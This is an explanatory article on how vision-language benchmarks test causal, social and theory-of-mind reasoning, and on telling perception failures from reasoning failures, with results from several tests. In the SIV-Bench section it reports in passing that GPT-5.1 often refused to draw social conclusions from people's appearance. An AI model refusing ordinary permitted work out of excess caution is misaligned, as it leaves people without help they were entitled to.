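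Knowing what would have happened without an event is not always enough to identify the cause. If rain wets a road just before a water truck would have sprayed it, the rain caused the road to be wet, even though the road would have been wet without it. Tests therefore need both explanatory and counterfactual questions, and a model can be good at one kind and bad at the other.

The source of the ground truth limits what a high score can support:

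| Source of the answer | Example | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator reruns the scene | CLEVRER | The model can work out the effects of a change in that simulated world. | Whether it can do so with real objects |
| Designers wrote the rules | CausalVLBench | The model follows the rules, if the score covers only the variables that should change. | Whether it could discover the rules itself |
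| Reversed captions | VQA-Causal | The model knows which of two events causes the other. | Whether it used the picture |
| Most viewers agree | *CausalVQA* | The model expects what people expect. | Whether people are right |
| A language model wrote the answers | CounterVQA, CCRV-Bench | The model agrees with another model's account of the causes. | Whether that account is right, beyond the share that people checked |

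A laboratory could get closer to a real counterfactual by filming an event twice and changing one thing, such as rolling a ball down a ramp with and without a block in the way. The two runs would always differ in other small ways, but repeating each several times would show how much the outcome varies by itself. This works only for events that a laboratory can repeat, which excludes something like a football match.

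## What have questions about people's minds and relationships shown?

Someone watching a recording of a football match has to infer why a player passed the ball. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and other mental states to people. Social reasoning is broader and also covers relationships, manners, and what people will do next.

Psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes three main accounts. Some psychologists think that people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, others that people imagine themselves in somebody else's place, and others that the brain has a specialised module for this. VQA tests measure only the answers, so a high score does not favour any of these accounts.

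A picture can show a face, a posture, where somebody is looking and what blocks the view, but not a belief or a memory, and the same movement often has several possible explanations. An example in *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows Debbie sitting alone at a formal dinner and reaching for a phone. At that point, the accepted explanation is that she is curious. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photograph, and the accepted explanation becomes that she feels isolated and wants to reconnect with the people she loves.

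### A false belief, step by step

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories in which a character believes something the audience knows is false. Children usually start to answer correctly at four or five. *CoMMET* (2026) adapts such stories from picture booklets. In one of them, Leo's mother thinks he wants a red race car. While she is waiting, Leo sees a blue robot and changes his mind. The question is what she thinks he wants.

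The mother doesn't know that Leo has changed his mind, so the right answer is the race car. A model that answers "the blue robot" has confused what the viewer knows with what she knows. *CoMMET* also includes a question about which toy Leo wants, and the answer is the robot. A model that answers "robot" to both questions has followed the events but lost track of who knows about them. A model that answers "race car" to both has probably missed the change of mind.

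A model could still use a shortcut to answer these two questions. If it has read many such stories, it may have learned that the answer to "What does she think?" is always the outdated one. A tester can catch this by adding a version in which the mother hears Leo ask for the robot.

| What the model does | Mother doesn't know: what does she think he wants? | Mother doesn't know: what does he want? | Mother heard him: what does she think he wants? |
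|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of what she knows | race car (right) | robot (right) | robot (right) |
| Assumes she knows what the viewer knows | robot (wrong) | robot (right) | robot (right) |
| Always gives the outdated answer about beliefs | race car (right) | robot (right) | race car (wrong) |
| Misses the change of mind | race car (right) | race car (wrong) | race car (wrong) |

A single photograph usually can't show how a false belief came about, though a series of pictures can. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) address this by stating in the question what the person doesn't know, while the photograph shows the real situation, so most of the information about the belief is in the text.

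### From simulated homes to short films

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first theory-of-mind test to combine video with text. It has 134 computer-generated videos of a person looking for everyday objects at home, and 600 two-option questions about the person's goals and beliefs. Each question comes with a written account of the scene and the person's actions (*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, 2025).

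To answer, a model has to work backwards from behaviour to the mind behind it. Jin and colleagues built a system that does this explicitly, using a method called Bayesian inverse planning:

P(goal and belief | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal and belief) × P(goal and belief)

Someone who opens a kitchen cupboard may want the wine and know it is there, or may want the milk and wrongly think it is there. She would very likely open the cupboard in either case, so her action alone isn't enough to tell which is true. Knowing what she saw earlier helps, for example that she already found the milk in the fridge.

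Jin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time lacked robust theory of mind. According to Al Nazi and colleagues, GPT-4V was very good at recognising true beliefs but failed systematically on false ones. A model that treated everyone as knowing what the viewer knows would produce the same pattern, just as a model that always answers "the same" gets every question about an unchanged amount right in Conservation-Bench.

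*MuMA-ToM* (2024) points out that the test's video and text each covered everything that happened, so nobody could tell what a model had got from the video. To fix this, some scenes in *MuMA-ToM* describe half of an event in words and show the other half on video.

Simulated scenes of a person searching a kitchen also include little social interaction. *MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 168 short films with human actors. Sixteen annotators wrote 2,335 four-option questions about what characters know, want, believe, intend, feel and perceive, and about sarcasm and other non-literal speech. One question is why a woman didn't protect herself from a man. The answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him, so a model has to consider what she could see as well as what the camera shows.

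The models got either the scene in question, about 42 seconds on average, or the film from its beginning up to that point, about six and a half minutes on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Scene, transcript only | Scene, with video | Film so far, transcript only | Film so far, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
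| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 56.2 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.4 | 44.3 | 41.3 | 38.1 |

People averaged 86.3%, and the majority answer of three people was right 91.0% of the time. All the models scored far lower, and they got most of their correct answers from the dialogue. After correcting for the 25% chance level, LLaVA-Video-72B kept 87% of its accuracy when it couldn't see the scenes, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 67%. What people say is legitimate evidence of what they think, but if the transcript is enough for most of the correct answers, the test is weak evidence of whether a model can read a face.

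Seeing more of the film didn't help the models, possibly because the video models got 64 frames whether they saw only the scene or the film so far. That is about three frames every two seconds for an average scene, but only one every six seconds for the average film so far, so the models could easily miss a glance.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues also tried to stop models from guessing. While annotators were writing the wrong options, a language model answered each question six times without the film, with the options reordered each time. If it was right at least five times, the software flagged the options as too easy. This check catches options that give the answer away completely but often misses smaller hints. If the language model could always rule out two wrong options and then guessed independently each time, the software would flag the options only about 11% of the time.

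Later models haven't clearly done better. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) report 70.7% on these questions for GPT-4o, 64.8% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash and 63.0% for the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to understand people less well than GPT-4o. Differences in how readily models commit to a view about somebody's feelings could explain part of the gap, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

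### Judging a relationship by its setting

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) has 5,455 five-option questions about 2,792 TikTok and YouTube clips, which show 14 kinds of relationship, such as parent and child or boss and employee. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve models in the main comparison, correctly answered 85% of questions about visible things such as actions and expressions. It scored 54% on feelings, intentions and relationships, and 60% on what would happen next or under different circumstances.

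Questions about relationships were often the hardest. Models tended to mistake a boss and an employee for colleagues, and a coach and a player for teammates. Some relied on the setting and labelled people in a classroom as teacher and student whatever they were doing. In one case, models called two friends teammates although they were wearing the uniforms of different teams. These errors come from stereotypes about places and clothes, which give the right answer for most ordinary videos, so a test made up only of typical scenes would reward models for using them.

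Words mattered much less here than in the short films. Adding subtitles for the dialogue raised scores by 0.15% on average, and removing the text on the screen lowered them by 0.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 1.4% without the sound.

The scores are hard to compare with people's, because Kong and colleagues tested people only on the 200 questions that models found hardest. On these, people scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%. Choosing questions because models fail them is bound to widen the gap. GPT-5.1 also often refused to draw social conclusions from people's appearance, which human viewers did readily. This lowered its score, but it may reflect training for caution more than an inability to draw such conclusions.

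A multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model relied on the classroom or on how the people behaved. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore also collected people's reasoning. For 272 videos, people wrote 1,486 chains of reasoning with 5,777 steps in total. The steps refer to something visible, something said, a tone of voice, or knowledge from outside the video, so researchers can check whether a model uses the same kinds of evidence as people. Villa-Cueva and colleagues object that the clips last at most a minute, and that language models can do well on the answer options of the dataset the clips come from without any context.

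### Stories with more than one ending

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 532 questions, each with six options, based on clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids in which the player's choices change the story. The game shows a flowchart of all the possible paths in each chapter, and recordings exist of the different branches, so the researchers could establish what would have happened if a character had acted differently.

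In one game scene, a negotiator has to decide whether to send away a police helicopter. The clip shows the branch in which it leaves, and the question is what would have followed most directly if the negotiator had refused. The correct answer is that the character on the roof becomes more agitated, as happens in the branch where the helicopter stays. GPT-4o chose an option about wind from the rotor blades, which sounds realistic for police work but has no role in the game. Another question gives the bad outcome, and the task is to identify its cause. Models often chose the character's personality instead of the helicopter.

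The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would earn about 17%.

| Subject of the question | Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 74 | 93 | 84 | 85 | 73 |
| Next action | 78 | 88 | 67 | 74 | 59 |
| Emotions | 120 | 91 | 70 | 77 | 62 |
| Changes in a relationship | 94 | 89 | 83 | 55 | 33 |
| Moral dilemmas | 21 | 86 | 67 | 29 | 29 |
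| What would have happened | 50 | 88 | 62 | 50 | 36 |
| What led to an outcome | 95 | 86 | 71 | 56 | 38 |

Six of the eight models did significantly worse on the last two rows than on the first three. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall, was one of the two exceptions. People scored 87% and 91% on the same two groups of rows, a difference that could be due to chance.

On SIV-Bench, by contrast, most models did better on "what if" questions than on predicting what would really happen next. This may be because a language model wrote many of the benchmark's questions and answers, so they probably reflect what usually happens, which other language models have also learned. In the game, the scriptwriters decided what would happen, and their decisions are less predictable. The story is also fictional, so a real person in the same situation might react differently.

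For 41.5% of the relationship questions, the answer comes from a symbol that the game displays in the clip, such as an arrow showing that a relationship has improved. A model that reads the symbol doesn't need to understand the characters. Gemini 3 Pro received the full video and scored 83% on the relationship questions. GPT-4o scored 55%, but it received only 32 still frames, one every two or three seconds for a typical clip, and could have missed a symbol that appeared briefly. The chance to see these symbols can't fully explain the differences in score, though, because Qwen3-Omni also received the full video and scored only 33%.

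**The traps.** Huang and colleagues built each wrong option around a particular mistake:

- A visual trap reads a feeling into a visible sign, such as a smile or a tear, that the game's record contradicts.
- A logic trap relies on something that never happened in the clip.
- An interpretation trap exaggerates a tactical move into cruelty or abuse.
- A knowledge trap applies a rule from outside the game, like the option about the rotor blades.
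- An attribution trap blames somebody's character for something the situation caused.

For each type of trap, they calculated:

trap rate = wrong answers that chose this type ÷ all wrong answers

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly, they mostly chose knowledge and visual traps, while a smaller open model tended to choose logic traps. Each question has one wrong option of each of the five types, so choosing among them at random would give a rate of 20% for every type. The rates are shares of a model's wrong answers, so a high rate for one type doesn't mean that the model chooses it often. GPT-4o could have a higher rate for knowledge traps than a weaker model and still choose fewer of them in total. The rates also depend on how tempting each option is, and some types may be easier to write well.

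When Huang and colleagues removed the audio, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about 6%, with the largest losses on questions about emotions and the causes of outcomes. A character may stand in a friendly posture while making a threat, and a model that can't hear the words will tend to base its answer on the posture. But sound is not essential for all of these questions, since GPT-4o without audio still beat Gemini 3 Pro with audio on emotions and next actions.

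### Familiar plots and cheerful answers

A model may have been trained on reviews, summaries and fan pages that describe the plot of a well-known film or game. Villa-Cueva and colleagues chose short films partly because other researchers had found that language models contained much less knowledge of them than of the sitcom *Friends*. Huang and colleagues used *Detroit*, a famous game with many online guides, so they replaced 155 names and terms in the text. For example, the character Connor became "Agent Alpha" and androids became "synthetic agents". The clips still show the original characters, so a model might recognise the game.

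A model can also guess a person's feelings without knowing the story. Al Nazi and colleagues built CulturalToM-VQA to test theory of mind across cultures, using 394 photographs of rituals, festivals, family scenes and other social situations. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and two reviewers with a background in cultural studies checked them after 40 hours of preparation. Of the 7,092 questions, 5,095 remained. People scored 98.3% on a sample, and the best of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 93.9% on the full set.

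Removing the photographs made almost no difference to the newer models' accuracy. The photographs came from three existing collections, and the table shows accuracy for each.

| Collection | Qwen-VL-Chat (2023), no image | With image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), no image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | 39.8% | 60.9% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| CVQA | 39.1% | 61.7% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| FindingEmo | 37.3% | 55.9% | 90.5% | 92.9% |

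Al Nazi and colleagues give a convincing explanation. In one question, the choices for describing a group of children are disappointed, nervous, confused and happy together. Without the photograph, three Qwen models all chose the correct answer, "happy together". The reviewers had removed material that showed people in an undignified way, so the right answers tended to be pleasant, while many of the wrong ones were not. Companies also train their models to be polite and positive, and a model that always picks the kindest description will do very well on this test.

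Questions about false beliefs were the hardest, and no model answered more than 83% of them correctly. Kindness may be less useful there, since the answer depends on what somebody mistakenly thinks.

The test was meant to show whether models understand some cultures better than others, but it has too few photographs to show much. InternVL-3.5-8B dropped to about 70–75% on scenes from Argentina and Russia, while most models scored above 95% on scenes from Colombia and France. The comparison uses only 83 CVQA photographs for all the countries together, so one or two confusing pictures could produce a gap of that size. When a model can answer without the image, its score also gives little information about how well it reads a gesture or ritual from any country.

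### Who decides what somebody was thinking?

A simulator can supply the right answer to a question about physical events, but not to one about feelings or motives. For those questions, testers usually count an answer as correct if annotators agree on it, so a model's score measures how often it agrees with those annotators.

There is a good case for accepting this. Some questions about minds have answers that follow from the facts. If Leo's mother didn't hear him change his mind, she has no reason to think he wants the robot. In fiction, the writer decides what a character feels and the actors try to make it visible, so an audience that agrees is probably right. *SocialReasonBench* allows a rare check of this, because most of its answers come from the game's own record, not viewers' opinions. Five people answered the same 50 questions without seeing the key, and their majority answer matched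 it on 49. As with *CausalVQA*, agreeing with most people is also a reasonable aim for an assistant.

But the majority answers to the 50 questions leave out a lot of disagreement. All five people agreed on only 26 questions. Pairs of people agreed 77.8% of the time (a kappa of 0.73), and individuals matched the answer key on between 80% and 96% of the questions. All five were members of the research team.

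Real people are harder to read than characters in a game, and nobody asked the people in the TikTok clips what they were feeling. Kong and colleagues kept a disputed question only if all the annotators who checked it agreed. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many situations that reasonable people see differently, which are a large part of social life. The 20 annotators were well educated, spoke English and were 27 years old on average, while the clips come from several cultures, so the annotators may see a quarrel where the people in the video are having an ordinary conversation.

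Comparing people's individual scores with their majority vote can reveal errors in an answer key. In the CulturalToM-VQA sample of 481 questions, three people were right 98.20% of the time individually and 98.34% by majority vote. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that the mistakes were rare and uncorrelated, but if they had been uncorrelated, the majority would have scored about 99.9%. Most of the raters must have missed the same eight or so questions, which suggests that the key, written by GPT-4.1, is wrong or debatable on those questions. The gap is smaller for the short films, where three people averaged 86.3% individually and reached 91.0% by majority vote, compared with about 95% if their mistakes had been independent.

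Questions about people's motives can have more than one good answer. A person could be eating because of hunger and also to be with friends, so Chung and colleagues allowed several correct motives per question. When new people answered, they chose exactly the same set of motives as the answer key only 61% to 79% of the time, depending on the type of question. The best model for each type did so 31% to 53% of the time. A format with a single correct option would have hidden the disagreement among people.

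The moral dilemmas in *SocialReasonBench* are an extreme case, because the right answer is whatever most players of the game chose. Huang and colleagues say this measures whether a model can predict players' choices, not whether it knows what is right. Cuzzolin describes an account that casts doubt on any fixed answer key, in which people perceive each other's mental states directly and settle what they are talking about by interacting.

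Agreement among people seems to be good enough evidence of the right answer when the question is what a character saw or knows, and when a story's writers have settled the answer. It is much weaker evidence of a stranger's private motives in a video. Testers could report how people's answers were divided and give partial credit for a reasonable minority view, as Agrawal and colleagues did in 2015 when they counted any answer given by at least three people in ten. Chung and colleagues also warn against using tests like theirs to justify judging real people's motives in hiring, policing or schools.

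## When a model answers wrongly, did it fail to see or fail to reason?

A photograph shows a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. Asked what would need to happen before the robot could move by itself, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to make its motors turn the wheels. The correct answer is that somebody has to turn the robot over. The model could have failed to see that the robot was upside down, or it could have seen this but failed to infer that turning the wheels wouldn't move it.

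The item comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of everyday visual reasoning that the companies Scale AI and Elorian released in October 2026. A low score on a whole test is as ambiguous as this one answer. Suppose a model sees what it needs in a share s of the items and then draws the right conclusion in a share r of those. If it never gets an item right by luck:

score = s × r

A model that scores 50% may always see what it needs but reason correctly only half the time, or it may see what it needs half the time and then always reason correctly. It may also succeed at each step about 71% of the time. A tester needs a second measurement to tell these cases apart. If the same model scores 80% when it gets a perfect description instead of the picture, then it reasons correctly 80% of the time, and it must see what it needs 50 ÷ 80, or about 63%, of the time.

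To learn more about whether a model failed to see or failed to reason, testers can replace the picture with a description, ask only about what is visible, sort the wrong answers by cause, or let the model use tools to look again. None of these methods completely separates seeing from reasoning.

### Describing the picture in words

Descriptions work best as substitutes for pictures when the drawings are simple. Coordinates capture everything that matters in a DominoBench scene, but giving them to Claude models in place of the picture barely helped, so those models mostly failed at something other than reading the picture.

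Photographs are harder to put into words. Someone describing the robot must decide whether to mention that its wheels are in the air. Including that detail gives the model the clue it was supposed to pick out, and omitting it makes the question unanswerable. A higher score with descriptions can therefore come from better information about the scene or from the describer's choice of what matters.

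*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* compares eight open VLMs on nine VQA benchmarks, giving them either the image or a short caption in its place. In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model did as well or better with the caption. The models may see poorly, or the questions may need very little of what is in the image. The researchers favour the second explanation for many of the benchmarks. They also found that larger models depended less on the image, because they could answer more questions from general knowledge.

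Some tests give different models different versions of the same material. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test with questions about long PDF documents. Models that accept images usually get pictures of the pages along with the extracted text, while the others get only the text. If a text-only model does worse, the cause may be a missing chart rather than weaker reasoning.

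### Asking only about what is visible

A tester can also ask about the visible facts separately. Earlier examples pointed to reasoning as the weak step. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, nearly always answered correctly when asked whether an event had happened in a video, but rarely when asked what would have happened without it.

Asking a model about a visual detail is an imperfect check of what it saw, because the question itself mentions the detail. A model may correctly answer "Is the robot upside down?" and still overlook the robot's position when asked how the robot could move. A correct answer to the check shows that the model can see the detail, but not that it used the detail in its original answer.

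Other tests use only questions about what is visible in the image. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Leading models of the time often answered wrongly. *VisOnlyQA* (2024) introduced questions about geometric and numerical information in scientific figures to measure perception separately from reasoning. BabyVision (2026) uses basic visual tasks that young children find easy, and models did badly on it too.

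A low score on one of these tests is easier to interpret, since they require little reasoning once the model has seen the picture. But a high score would not show that the model can use what it sees. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is meant to test that ability with questions about what a scene implies.

### Information that models have but don't use

In another item from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a photograph shows a pile of debris and the question is what caused it. The reference answer is that the image doesn't reveal the cause, but GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake.

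Models often give such answers even when they have information that should stop them. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested eleven VLMs on 300 questions about unedited photographs. Half of the questions cannot be answered from the photograph. He and Chen first had the models answer the questions as usual, then asked them in a separate run whether each question was answerable.

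| | Eight open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions they recognised, ordinary answers | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Unanswerable questions they recognised, asked outright | 78.0% | 94.9% |
| Answerable questions they rejected, ordinary answers | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Answerable questions they rejected, asked outright | 22.8% | 31.6% |

When asked directly, the models also rejected many answerable questions, so part of the improvement comes from rejecting more questions overall. But that can't explain all of it, because a model that couldn't tell which questions were answerable would make the right decision 50% of the time, however many it rejected. The open models' share of right decisions rose from 56% to 78%, and the closed models' from 57% to 82%.

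He and Chen also examined the internal states of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They averaged its states for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, then used the difference between the averages as a scale for scoring new questions. In a late layer, a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one 92% of the time when they asked the model outright whether a question was answerable, and 90% of the time when the model was simply answering. The model had nearly as much information about the missing evidence in both cases, but it seldom acted on it in ordinary answers.

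This kind of failure is neither a failure to see nor a failure to reason. The researchers attribute it to training that mostly rewards models for producing an answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. When they trained the same model to choose between "answer" and "abstain" before writing anything else, its share of right decisions rose from 57% to 86%. Because this training used labelled examples, it may have taught the model something new as well as helping it use information it already had.

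The test is fairly well protected against shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the question text was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. On an older test, which had unanswerable questions created by blanking out table cells, a classifier could recognise nearly all the questions of one kind just by spotting the blanks. However, language models wrote He and Chen's questions and decided which had no answer. The researchers checked 100 items by hand and found 93% of the labels correct, so a few of the supposed failures may be reasonable answers.

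### How *Humanity's Sixth Sense* chose its questions

The test has 522 items, 288 with a photograph or other still image and 234 with a video. They cover four areas:

- Time: what happened before, what is causing an event, or what comes next, such as the result of switching a railway track.
- Space: what is hidden, what fits and what somebody can reach, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones.
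- People: what somebody wants or knows, and what manners require, such as why a person stops running after a bus.
- Context: patterns and consequences, such as the hidden label on a beaker in a row of numbered ones.

Trained annotators wrote 3,466 items under three rules. The rules excluded items whose answers would become obvious if part of the picture were enlarged, since these would test only eyesight. They also excluded items that needed calculation or specialist knowledge, and items whose answers people could reasonably dispute. Review cut the set to 1,164 items after the first round, then to 559 and finally to 522, each approved by three reviewers besides its author.

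The model answers in its own words. A model judge, Claude Opus 5, compares the answer with a checklist of criteria drawn from the reference answer and marks it right only if it meets all of them. Most items have only one criterion.

Twenty people answered the same questions in the same free-form way and scored 93.1%. They were unsure about 63 items, but still got 85.7% of those right. The score was high partly because the reviewers kept only items they all agreed on. It shows that people can answer these questions, but not that they would do as well on everyday scenes in general.

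| Who answered | All items | Time | Space | People | Context | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
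| Kimi K3 | 25.5% | 33.1% | 27.4% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 29.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, nothing to look at | 6.6% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 11.7% |

GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 25 models in the original comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4% on a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, but that is too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to call it better, since each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers say that larger and more capable models have not closed the gap with people. The gap is still wide, but it is shrinking. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%.

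The blind test in the last row of the table shows that GPT-6 Astra got most of its right answers by using the images and videos. The few questions it answered correctly without them mostly had two possible answers, such as whether somebody rowed in front of a boat or behind it. The 6.6% blind score may be slightly too low, because the instructions for that run told the model not to guess if it lacked information.

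Questions about people were the hardest for 21 of the 25 models. Models averaged 24.4% on them and 34.1% on the other three areas. Three quarters of the questions about people use videos, compared with 37% of the rest, and videos were harder than images for 23 models. If video lowers scores equally in every area, it explains only about 2 points of the 10-point gap. The videos also have no sound, so a model can't use dialogue as it could with the short films in MOMENTS.

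The grading seems reliable. Three judge models from different companies re-graded five models, agreed with one another on more than 96% of the answers, and ranked the models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest, by about 2.4 points. No judge showed signs of favouring its own company's models. But the judges aren't given the image or video and are instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the reference answers.

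### Sorting 8,573 wrong answers

To find out why models failed, the researchers then had Claude Opus 5 read the question, the reference answer and the model's reply for every failed first attempt by 24 of the models, and assign each failure one main cause.

| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (53%) | Misidentified an object, a person or somebody's role | 19.9% |
| | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% |
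| | Misread which way something faces | 12.0% |
| | Took things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space | 9.1% |
| Inference about what the scene doesn't show (41%) | Missed the decisive clue | 21.3% |
| | Misread movement or the order of events | 7.9% |
| | Misread something invisible from its traces, such as a force | 7.4% |
| | Misread an intention, feeling or relationship | 4.4% |
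| Reasoning (5%) | Three causes, such as misjudging what a person could see from where they stand | 5.3% |

According to these figures, models' wrong answers come mostly from failures to see, often from failures to infer, and very rarely from failures to reason. But this breakdown depends on how the researchers classified a few large categories of error.

A model that misses the decisive clue may not have seen it. If those failures are counted as perception, perception accounts for 74% of the failures instead of 53%. Other categories could move from perception to inference. A photograph is flat, so judging whether a sign hangs above a car or far behind it means inferring depth from shadows and sizes. Judging whether something fits can also require inference. When asked whether two more books would fit on a shelf, GPT-6 Astra said no, because the last book was almost touching the separator.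 The reference answer is yes, because somebody could push the leaning books upright and make room. If those two categories move to inference, perception falls to 32%.

So the same labels support any figure from about a third to about three quarters. The first category is also mixed, since it includes mistaking somebody's role. Working out who is in charge of a meeting is much closer to social inference than to visual perception, and the first category accounts for 40% of the failures on questions about social roles and norms.

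The labeller also had little to go on. GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 30 tokens, about two dozen words, and its reply about the robot doesn't show whether it had detected the wheels in the air. The researchers found that when five or more models failed an item, typically 80% of them failed for the same cause, which they treat as a sign that models share the same weaknesses. That may be true, but the labeller saw the same question and reference answer for every model's answer to an item, which would also make it more likely to give the same label. The re-grading by three judges tested the marks, not these labels.

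An error in seeing can also hide an error in reasoning. If a model misreads which way a fish is facing and so gets the fish's path wrong, the answer doesn't show whether the model would have predicted the path correctly from the right direction. The 5% for reasoning is therefore the share of failures that the labeller could trace to reasoning, not the rate at which models reason badly.

A test with more technical pictures has a similar problem. For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) wrote 161 questions about images that biologists work with, such as microscope pictures and maps of DNA. They also used a language model to sort the errors, and attributed 83% to 93% of each model's errors to misreading the image. One task was to find the features on a DNA map that were at least 600 units long. GLM-4.6V included a feature because that kind is "typically" long enough, instead of measuring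 it on the map. The model got the length wrong, but seems to have done so by relying on what it already knew rather than by misreading the picture.

### More thinking and more frames

Changing the conditions gives evidence that doesn't depend on labels. If a model sees everything it needs but stops thinking too early, more thinking should help. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested three models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before answering. GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points overall from the lowest level to the highest, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3.

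The improvement was uneven. Across the three models and four areas, the highest level scored best in only five of the twelve comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's score on working out past events fell from 64% to 50% between two levels, a difference of seven questions out of 50 that could be chance. The researchers conclude that deliberate thinking is not the main thing these questions require. That fits Gemini's results better than those of GPT-6 Astra, whose score on questions about people rose by 15.5 points.

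Letting a model think longer also doesn't isolate reasoning from perception, because the model can draw on the image again at every step and so has more chances to notice something.

Varying the number of video frames tests an earlier step, whether the evidence reached the model at all. The researchers gave four models between 10 and 500 frames of each video. Half of the videos last more than 76 seconds, so with 10 frames a model often sees less than one frame every seven seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored 34% with 10 frames, 45% with 100 and 52% with 500. The other three models gained 6 to 9 points between 10 and 500 frames, which is within the margins of error. GPT-6 Astra therefore gained 18 points without any change in its ability to see or reason, so testers who give a model too few frames can mistake the effect of that choice for a weakness in the model.

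### Letting the model look again

A model can also run programs that crop, enlarge, brighten or measure a picture before it answers. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode let models work this way, as agents. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tried two of them on 388 of its items, and Lau and colleagues used all three on VIALS.

| Test | Model and program | One look | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
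| | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |
| VIALS | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% |
| | Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% |
| | GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% |

Lau and colleagues attribute the improvement with tools on VIALS to a "perception gap", because the model evidently had the scientific knowledge and only needed to see the image better. They attribute the remaining failures, about 35% of the tasks for the best agent, mostly to a separate "interpretation gap".

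This is a reasonable first estimate, but tools do more than improve a model's perception. The agents on VIALS used 10 to 432 times as many tokens as answering from a single look, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The gain also depends on the agent program. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.6 points in Codex and 13.9 in OpenCode, though its perception was the same in both. Measuring a distance by counting pixels is also a different skill from judging it by eye.

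The error labels from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* support the same conclusion. Across the four combinations in the table, tools reduced failures labelled perception by 17%, from 537 to 446, and failures labelled inference by 29%, from 357 to 252. Missed clues, the largest category of inference errors, fell from 154 to 110. If tools only helped models see, and the labels were accurate, perception errors should have fallen more than inference errors. Some of the errors labelled inference were probably failures to notice something.

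Enlarging the images made almost no difference to one kind of perception error, in which models assume that objects overlapping in the picture are lined up in space. This error caused 102 failures before enlargement and 101 after, because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

Tools can make this mistake worse. One photograph shows a lightbulb hanging above a bald man, and the question is where the bulb would land if it fell. The correct answer is behind him, as the light on his head shows. Claude Opus 5 got this right in all three attempts with a single look. As an agent, it cropped and enlarged the picture, calculated the centre of the bulb, and drew a vertical line down from it. The line passed through the man's head, so the agent answered that the bulb would land there. It had written that the bulb might be hanging behind him, but it dismissed the idea. Its measurements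 of the picture were precise, but they didn't show how far the bulb was from the camera.

So some of the failures that remain after tool use are failures of perception rather than interpretation. The agent in this example misjudged depth, which the researchers count as a perceptual error.

### When a score with tools stops measuring sight

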